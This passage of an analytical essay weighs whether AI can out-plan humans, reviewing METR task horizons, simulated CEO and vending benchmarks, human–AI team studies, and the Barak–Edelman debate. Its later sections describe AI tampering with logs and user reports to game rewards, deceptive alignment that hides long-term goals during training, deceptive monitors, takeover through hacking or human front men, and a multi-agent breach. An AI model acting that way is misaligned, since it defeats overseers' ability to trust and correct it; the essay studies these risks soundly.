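Sinha and colleagues then gave models a long task that required no planning and no outside knowledge. The models received a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, they had to look up a word's number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models almost always got the first turn right. Yet even the best, the open model Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

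The models also became less accurate as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues inserted errors into the record of a model's earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the more likely the model was to make another, and this was also true of larger models.

Thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, were hardly affected by past mistakes and could do far more steps in one turn. Without such reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps. R1, the thinking version, managed more than 100, and GPT-5 managed more than 2,100.

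Adding numbers isn't chaotic, and the models had every figure they needed, so their failures must have come from engineering limits. A change in how developers trained and ran the models removed much of the problem. An AI's failure at a long task is weak evidence that the future is too unpredictable for AI to plan for.

Success at a long task is also weak evidence that AI can plan far ahead. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a computer can check the results. Such work requires almost no forecasting of the outside world. METR also says that its human completion times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole.

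METR's results are somewhat relevant to the reply that strategy needs correction more than foresight. Its typical long task is similar to debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem. METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task. Longer horizons therefore suggest that AI is getting better at noticing what went wrong and trying something else. Strategists need this ability too, though mistakes in a market may take years to discover, rather than the minutes it usually takes in a program.

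### Judgement and research priorities

METR's newest tests include work that a computer can't easily check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) gives an update on abilities that could speed up AI research. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review.

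Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff thought none of the designs were useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results fit the training argument well. Newsroom America points out that reinforcement learning has produced large gains in coding and mathematics, but is harder to use where success is hard to define or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction. But the results provide little evidence about chaos. Scoring a philosophical argument doesn't require any prediction, so AI's weakness there can't come from the unpredictability of the future, and better training might remove it.

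AI companies' research is a good place to look for the same division, because it combines checkable programming with decisions about what to study. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built what it calls an automated research intern, which does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and OpenAI said people still set its research priorities.

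A follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, estimates how often agents complete research tasks on their own:

| Human time needed | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In March, agents succeeded on the longer tasks a little over half as often as on the shorter ones, and in October about three-quarters as often. If agents failed at a constant rate throughout a task, a 46% success rate would fall to about 21% on tasks twice as long. The actual drop was smaller than that and shrinking, at least for tasks of up to eight hours. Success rates also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring a training run to 25% for writing the software that runs finished models.

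In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data like these correct METR's chart. He says that real work is messier than a benchmark, and that figures from inside OpenAI and Google show AI can handle only much shorter tasks there. He adds that between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than projections from METR's chart implied. This is a good reason not to apply METR's horizons directly to office work. But researchers may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would make progress look slower than it is.

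METR investigated Anthropic's research for 11 weeks and published its findings in November. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic had made about two years' worth of progress in one year, mostly because of AI. Human researchers remained in control and used AI largely as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

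Both companies therefore resemble Barak and Edelman's firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers. But a company might keep people in charge because it doesn't trust its AI or because somebody has to answer to investors and regulators, so this doesn't show that AI would be bad at setting priorities. METR's test of AI-designed evaluations is better evidence because it measured the models' judgement directly.

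### AI in charge of a company

Researchers at Cambridge Judge Business School tested AI as a chief executive in 2024. Heise's *AI as boss* describes the game they used, a rough simulation of the American car industry. The 344 human players were students from Asian universities and managers from a South Asian bank, and OpenAI's GPT-4o played the same game. According to Entrepreneur, players had to make their company as valuable as possible and avoid being fired by a virtual board for as long as they could.

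The researchers published the results in Harvard Business Review as "AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs". According to Cambridge Judge Business School's summary, GPT-4o was better than the human players at strategic decisions about profit and market share, but did badly when something unpredictable disrupted the market. Entrepreneur reports that Hamza Mudassir, one of the researchers, told Business Insider the model didn't last well in the job because it coped poorly with abrupt changes and with changes that required new ways of thinking.

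This result seems to fit Barak and Edelman's argument only partly. AI did better in stable conditions and worse when the future became unpredictable. But by their argument, if nobody can foresee a shock and simple rules are then the best anyone can do, a clever player and an ordinary one should do about equally well. GPT-4o instead did worse. Some human players apparently had a skill that it lacked, perhaps keeping money in reserve or abandoning a plan quickly. The same skill could help a better AI survive shocks.

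The experiment is limited in other ways. The human players weren't experienced chief executives, the game came from the researchers' own education company, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

Another simulation, which business schools use to teach MBA students, makes players balance profit now against their position later. Some reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025 scored higher than the average of past student groups. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, which came out later in 2025, scored lower than both that average and the earlier models, partly because they focused too much on the company's core business.

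The task horizons METR measures rose quickly over the same period, but the models' results in this simulation got worse. This is some of the more direct evidence that models can become able to complete longer tasks without getting better at long-range strategy. But this is only one simulation, and a habit of favouring the core business may be fairly easy to train away.

### Vending machines and simulated markets

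Running a small business requires few difficult decisions, so doing it for a long time mainly tests whether an agent can keep going. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had AI models run a simulated vending machine. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed the machine well and ordered new products from suppliers. In its shortest run, it couldn't stock the machine, searched for a support team that didn't exist and announced that the business was closing. It then sent an emergency email about unauthorised fees after the supposed closure.

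The same model produced both runs, so a lack of business knowledge can't explain the failure. The model got into difficulty over an ordinary delivery and didn't recover, so the cause wasn't a failure to foresee distant events either. The models in Sinha and colleagues' experiment similarly made more mistakes after their first ones. In a successor, Vending-Bench 2, models run the business for a simulated year, and the best now finish with several times the money they started with.

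In 2025, Anthropic tried the same thing with real customers in Project Vend, where a version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because Claude sold some items below cost and let employees talk it into discounts. A human shopkeeper could have avoided both mistakes without forecasting anything.

*AutoVend* (2026) is a harder test, in which an agent manages a network of vending machines from a shared warehouse and pays for every visit to restock one. Four of the five AI agents tested did worse than a baseline that followed fixed rules for managing stock.

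If chaos were the main problem, the agents should have roughly tied with the rule-based baseline, since they could have followed similar rules themselves. They did worse, which suggests that they made avoidable mistakes. More capable agents might therefore match the baseline fairly soon, but that would only show that they had stopped making such mistakes. To show an advantage in strategy, they would have to beat the baseline clearly and keep doing so over longer periods.

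*CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) has AI agents run eight companies that compete for 500 simulated days. Each agent decides on prices, purchasing, marketing, research and service, and sees the results only after a delay. To measure one agent's effect, Yan and colleagues replace it with a standard policy and run the same market again. Most of the eight agents had negative average returns, and an agent could make money for its own company while the market as a whole lost money.

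*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori et al., 2026) simulates a smaller economy in which six agents run coffee farms, roasting companies and shops for 90 simulated days. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, closely followed by GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark compares AI models only with each other, so it doesn't test whether either would beat a person. The negative returns in *CEO Arena* have the same limitation, because human chief executives might also lose money in that market.

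### What a fair test over years would need

A fair test would need human competitors, but *CoffeeBench* and *CEO Arena* pit AI agents against each other. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) tests how models move resources between parts of a company. Its proposed next steps include longer decision horizons and comparisons with MBA students or practising executives. The human competitors would also need short-term AI, because Barak and Edelman's claim is about people who have it.

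The test would also have to vary the length of the contest. A win over people across 500 simulated days doesn't show whether the AI's advantage is growing or fading. Researchers could run the same company for a month, a year and ten years and compare the AI's lead at each length. The lead should shrink as the contest gets longer if Barak and Edelman are right, and grow if the reply about small wins is right.

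A simulation can cover ten years in an afternoon, but its designers decide how predictable its world is. *CEO-Bench* (2026) has an agent run a start-up for 500 simulated days, and some mistakes show up only later, when customers leave or the company's reputation suffers. If its designers had made customers less predictable, foresight would have helped less. A simulation can measure how well an AI handles a given amount of unpredictability, but not how unpredictable real markets are.

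Testing AI chief executives at real companies would settle that question, but luck affects results so much that researchers would need many companies. Suppose each AI chief executive competes with one human rival for ten years and has a 55% chance of finishing ahead. Researchers would need about 780 such pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If the AI had a 60% chance, they would still need about 190 pairs.

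The AI in the test would also be long out of date by the end of ten years. Replacing it with newer models would be more realistic, but would make it hard to separate the benefits of good strategy from those of better technology. A cheaper first step would be to give a few hundred small shops to AI managers and a few hundred similar shops to people with AI tools, then compare their profits after three months, one year and three years. This would cover only simple businesses, but it would show whether the AI managers' lead or deficit changes over time with real customers.

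## Whether people with short-term AI could keep pace

Barak and Edelman base their conclusion on how AI would compare with people who have short-term AI. Comparing shops run by AI with shops run by people who have AI tools would test this. The outcome depends a lot on how good the tools would be and how well people could use them.

They expect short-term AI tools to be good partly because engineers may be able to extract useful short-term parts from long-term systems, and partly because checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. Physicists needed several scientific revolutions to discover quantum mechanics, but undergraduates now learn it with brains no better than those of the ancient Greeks. In the same way, people could use an AI's proof or battery design even if they could never have come up with it themselves. Checking helps less with strategy, where the full justification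 may be too long for anyone to verify.

Attackers and defenders would also have the same tools. If AI can search a program for security flaws, the program's owner can run the search first and fix what it finds. Barak and Edelman hope that short-term AI will let people prove mathematically that far more of their software is secure. Such defences also work against human criminals, so they are worth having even if no AI ever tries to take control.

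Narayanan and Kapoor make a related argument in "AI as Normal Technology". They think people's power comes more from their tools than from their biology, so the fair comparison is between AI and people who use AI. On this view, better AI strengthens both sides. But it may not strengthen them equally, because a person may be unable to use everything the AI can do.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote some of the most detailed objections in the discussion of Barak and Edelman's essay. He agreed that AI's comparative advantage would probably be in short, well-defined work and that people could stay competitive for longer on big-picture questions. He also thought AI probably wouldn't take over, putting the risk at 10–20%. But he doubted that the short-term tools would reliably keep serving people's interests.

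Christiano thought that extracting short-term parts from long-term systems had so far been extremely difficult, and he didn't regard Stockfish's borrowing from AlphaZero as a successful example. Edelman agreed that, more likely than not, it would be extremely hard. Barak suggested that this may be unnecessary because developers will train most systems on short-term goals from the start. The argument then depends on whether such training produces systems with only short-term goals.

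### How short-term training could produce long-term goals

Christiano illustrates his first mechanism with a business owner who wants an AI to write good code. The owner can read the code and ask the AI to explain it, or can run it and see what users report in the first hour. The better the AI is at programming, the less the owner learns from reading its code, so the owner faces pressure to judge the code by its results.

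But rewarding the AI for good results also rewards it for writing code that makes the results look good. The AI could learn to alter logs, fake user reports or hide evidence of faults. Suppose the owner discovers this a month later and trains the AI on these incidents as examples of what not to do. The AI might learn not to tamper, or it might learn to avoid only the tampering that people would eventually discover. In the latter case, its goals now depend on what people find out months later, although the owner only wanted an hour's work from it.

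This can happen even if nobody trains the AI on the incidents. Christiano imagines that 5% of AI systems have long-term goals and behave well for now, while the other 95% have short-term goals and tamper whenever it benefits them. Suppose each round of checks catches half of the remaining tamperers, and their owners replace them with copies of the systems that passed. After five rounds, only about 3 tamperers are left for every 5 systems with long-term goals, so the systems with long-term goals have grown from 5% to more than 60% of the total.

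In 2022, Christiano made what he called a wild guess that there was a 40% chance of serious problems with tampering if developers kept using roughly the same techniques.

Edelman objected that this would require companies to ignore the danger. He thought even a superhuman AI would find it very hard to hide its tampering almost perfectly, and that people would be alarmed once they discovered some of the damage. Companies would also have a selfish reason to act. A deceptive AI would harm the company that employs it, much as a dishonest accountant would, whereas a factory's carbon emissions mostly harm other people. Companies spend a lot of money to avoid employing dishonest accountants.

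Another reader expected companies to respond by training away the visible symptoms. Fraud by AI systems would become rarer, regulators would require everyone to use the same training method, and few people would ask whether the systems had become honest or just more careful. The reader compared this with the overuse of antibiotics, where each prescription makes sense on its own but together they spread resistant bacteria. Christiano took a middle view, that companies would probably adopt a fairly easy technical solution if one existed, but would otherwise be under strong pressure to take the shortcut.

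His second mechanism, deceptive alignment, doesn't require any tampering. Suppose an AI acquires a long-term goal during training. If it performs badly, training will change the goal, so it has a reason to perform well until training is over. Almost any long-term goal gives it this reason, whereas very few short-term goals would produce equally good performance, so you can't tell from good results in training which kind of goal an AI has. Christiano gave this a 25% chance of becoming a serious problem that simple fixes wouldn't solve.

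Edelman found the idea speculative but plausible. He thought training might favour the honest system, because a system whose goal is simply to do the task can improve with every example. A deceptive one has to work out, within each task, how doing it well would serve its hidden goal.

He also argued that Hypothesis 2 would be true only if deception were extremely consistent, because people could use any powerful systems that really had only short-term goals. Christiano agreed that inconsistent deception would be much less dangerous, but people might be unable to tell which systems to trust. If each of 20 systems guarding a network independently had a 10% chance of being deceptive, the chance that all 20 were honest would be only 12%. The honest majority might expose the others, though, if people had set the systems to monitor each other.

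Neither mechanism requires the AI to be good at long-range planning. Christiano thought an AI that was worse at it than humans could still hide its mistakes, because hiding them is a short-term task. These objections are therefore consistent with Claim 1, but they challenge the assumption that people's AI would fight for them, since the systems meant to defend people might join the other side.

A system could also behave like a long-term planner without having any lasting goal. One reader imagined an AI whose short-term task is to write the best possible ten-year plan for a company. It then carries out the first step, writes a new plan and repeats the process. Developers could train it to imitate plans by human experts, without waiting ten years for a reward. The reply was that this is an interesting middle ground but closer to long-term AI. That seems right, but a company that bought such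 a product might believe it was using short-term AI.

### Telling the tools what to do

Kosoy objected that people might not know which short-term goals to give their AI. She imagined people with short-term AI fighting a cyberwar against a long-term AI. Even if every important step takes only short-term work, somebody still has to define each one well enough for the AI to do it.

Barak answered that defenders don't need perfectly specified software. Attackers would look for unknown flaws to exploit and defenders would look for the same flaws to fix, as they do now, and AI would help both without necessarily favouring either. Kosoy replied that she doubted a person with short-term AI is equivalent to a much more capable person, at least for any kind of short-term AI that people could easily specify. Her point, she said, wasn't about the balance between attack and defence.

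Another reader gave a concrete example in which both sides have a copy of the same chatbot. The chatbot often misunderstands what people want, which makes it less useful to them. A long-term AI with the same abilities built in might not have this problem, because it wouldn't have to put its wishes into words, so it could get better results than people using the chatbot.

Barak himself gave an example of a badly chosen measure failing. To train the language model InstructGPT, OpenAI used a second model that predicted how people would score its answers. At first, people's actual scores rose along with the predicted ones. When the training went too far, the predicted scores kept rising while the actual scores fell. Barak took this as a reason to give AI concrete goals, such as making a website load faster. That works for websites, but there is no comparable measure of whether a merger was wise.

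He expects companies to deal with this partly by dividing up the work. One AI would propose a new feature and name the measure it should improve, another would write the code, and others would test it and evaluate the results. People could follow the argument for each feature even without understanding the code.

Christiano also expected this kind of division, but compared the managers to people with no technical knowledge overseeing a team of senior engineers building Amazon. The engineers argue about each other's proposals, and all care only about looking good today. He doubted that a layperson could settle such arguments. He thought people get good results from experts mainly through trust built up over many years. He was fairly optimistic that the arrangement could work somewhat beyond the human level, but thought nobody knew how far.

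### When the person is the slow part

Reading speed limits how much a human chief executive can learn about a company. One reader guessed that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, could absorb about 1,000 pages of company reports in a day if he did nothing else. Those pages would still leave out almost all of the company's information. The reader estimated that an AI chief executive could take in roughly 30 million times as much (about 7.5 orders of magnitude more) in the same time. It might notice, for example, that two distant departments could help each other, even if no person knew enough about both to see this.

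People might keep pace by having short-term AI read the data and tell the chief executive what matters. The reader thought this led to a dilemma. If the chief executive really makes the decisions, they are still limited by what one person can take in. If the AI systems' analysis effectively settles every decision, an arrangement another reader called "AI with a human peripheral", the chief executive is unnecessary and the company has built a long-term AI out of short-term ones.

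Barak replied that we should compare whole systems, since short-term AI would do the work that depends on memory and speed. Edelman added that even if smarter chief executives run companies better, AI tools might provide all of that benefit.

These replies deal with information better than with speed. Suppose a company's decision takes ten hours, nine for analysis and one for a person to think it over. If AI makes the analysis instant, the company decides ten times faster. Better AI can't speed up the decision any further unless the person spends less time thinking, a limit that an all-AI rival doesn't have.

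How much this matters depends on how quickly errors grow. In the earlier example of a system that doubles any deviation at each step, a planner who corrects every tenth step lets deviations grow 512 times larger than one who corrects every step. A company that trades shares might be in this position, but one that builds power stations probably isn't, because an extra hour of thought makes little difference to a ten-year project.

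A person can still be useful when the AI does nearly all the work. A board that accepts 99 of an AI's recommendations and rejects the 100th may have contributed a lot if that one would have ruined the company. To do this, the board must be able to recognise a ruinous plan and still be paying attention after 99 good ones.

### An AI that keeps its plans simple

Another reader thought Barak and Edelman's conclusion would offer little protection even if they were right about planning. An AI that gained nothing from elaborate long-term plans would use the skills in which it was far ahead to carry out short, simple plans, such as the takeover through hacked computers described earlier. If it also expected people to take it apart to extract its useful components, it would have a reason to act quickly.

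The reader applied the same reasoning to a friendly AI chief executive, whose best strategy might be to invent a treatment that makes people immortal and buy the whole world with it, rather than to study performance figures. The example is extravagant, but a large enough technical lead could make subtle strategy unnecessary, just as a company with the only cure for a common disease can succeed with a mediocre marketing plan.

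Barak and Edelman responded to a similar scenario by asking why an AI would be more likely to succeed than people with the same ambitions and good short-term AI. The reader who had proposed the scenario conceded that such people might succeed too, but would call this misuse of AI. Barak and Edelman replied that the same defences could then work against both the AI and the people misusing it. Countries could cooperate against anyone who tried to seize power, or threaten retaliation, as long as the AI wasn't much more capable than its human rivals.

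That condition is hard to meet, because a simple plan is most likely to work when one side is briefly far ahead. Defenders also have to be ready in time. A hospital that takes a month to install a security update gains little from having an AI write it in a minute.

Christiano thought computer security was unusual because defenders might plausibly win even against a much more capable attacker, though he didn't think this was true in 2022. He worried more about targets that are harder to protect, such as the human immune system, which people can't rewrite the way they can a faulty program.

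### Whom people would trust

People with AI advisers may have an advantage that doesn't depend on skill. One participant in the discussion argued that if such people were about as capable as an AI acting alone, they would win in practice because others would consider them less dangerous. Somebody who seeks power usually needs lenders, voters or allies, who care whom they are dealing with.

Barak agreed, saying that people usually choose a president based on how well the candidate seems to share their interests, not on cognitive ability. He credited Yafah Edelman, who had commented on a draft of the essay, with the point that an AI would have to be far better than human leaders before people trusted it to lead. Even a perfectly aligned AI would have to overcome this distrust.

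This could matter a great deal, since allies supplied nearly all of Cortés's army. But Kosoy pointed out that an AI could pretend to be a person or work through a front man. She expected plenty of volunteers if the job brought money and status. She also saw no reason why an AI couldn't be far better. If the people who dismiss the risks of AI persuade everyone else, the public will be less suspicious, which will weaken this defence.

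An AI that used a human front man for a long career in business or politics would need him to stay convincing for years. Banks, tax officials and journalists ask who controls a large company, and a rival would have good reason to find out. A front man therefore seems more useful for a quick plan.

### What happened to mixed teams in chess

Chess players have already tried working with machines. In 1998, a year after losing a match to the computer Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer, a format that became known as advanced chess. In a 2005 tournament open to any combination of people and machines, two amateurs using three ordinary computers finished ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with the machines had mattered more than strength at chess.

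According to Barak and Edelman, teams of humans and chess programs consistently beat programs playing alone in the 1990s and 2000s. But in 2022 they could find no major tournament for such teams, known as advanced chess, since the release of AlphaZero in 2017. They presume this is because programs had become so strong that a human partner would add nothing.

In correspondence chess, players may use programs and take days over a move. Nearly all games at the highest level now end in draws. This suggests that both sides are close to perfect play, so a stronger human or program would have little left to improve.

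In chess, people could still contribute to mixed teams of people and machines for years after machines overtook them, because people and machines had different weaknesses. The machines eventually lost the weaknesses that people had been covering, which is a reason to doubt that mixed teams would stay ahead permanently.

Chess is a limited parallel to business because it is the kind of short-term, checkable task in which Barak and Edelman expect AI to dominate. Their argument also holds even if mixed teams don't win, as long as the human partner isn't a serious handicap, and a chess player who simply accepts the program's moves isn't one.

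### Experiments on people working with AI

People working with an AI don't simply accept its answers, and this can make the team worse than its best member. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

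Two of the experiments show how this varies:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

The people identifying birds were better than the AI and seem to have known when to take its advice. The people judging reviews were barely better than chance, and sometimes overruled the AI when it was right. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern across the experiments, with teams tending to gain when people were better than the AI and lose when the AI was better. Teams also did worse at making decisions than at creating things such as text or images.

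It is hard to improve on a good adviser by overruling it. Suppose an AI answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and a person overrules it on a tenth of them. If the person chooses these at random, the team's accuracy falls to 82%. Overruling improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong on more than half of the questions the person picks, even though it is wrong on only a tenth of all questions.

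A later experiment with a language model found much the same thing. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with only their usual reference sources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. However, the doctors had no special training in using GPT-4, while the researchers carefully wrote the prompts it was given when working alone, so some of the gap may disappear with practice.

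If performance follows a bell curve, an average loss of 0.23 standard deviations means the better side would win about 56% of single comparisons. In the gambler's ruin example, a side that wins 55% of rounds almost always takes everything from a rival that starts with equal resources. A company only slightly handicapped by its human chief executive could therefore still lose a long enough series of contests, unless rivals could copy each other's gains.

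But these experiments mostly involve short tasks with known answers, so they can't show what a person would add to a ten-year strategy. If the pattern carries over, a human chief executive should help the company for as long as people are better at strategy than AI, and hold it back afterwards. The experiments don't show who is better at strategy, but they do weaken the hope that people could always keep up by adding their own judgement to a superior AI's.

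### A breach within days

In August 2026, METR reported that many AI agents, acting together, had caused a real security breach within days. The incident is relevant to the simple-plan objection because breaking into computers is short-term work. It also fits Kosoy's remark that AI may scale up better than people can. Large human groups work slowly because their members can exchange only so much information and don't fully trust each other.

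The incident is good evidence that numbers and speed can make up for a lack of long-range strategy, at least for long enough to do damage. People who check their systems once a week could miss such an attack entirely. Short-term AI could watch the systems continuously, but somebody has to authorize it to shut things down without waiting for a person, which makes the human side more like its opponent.

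One breach doesn't show that the agents could hold power for years, or that the same flaws would let them in again. To gain lasting power, they would have had to keep their access after people discovered them, and then turn it into money, machines or allies that nobody could take back. Meanwhile, the defenders would be using their own AI to repair the flaws.
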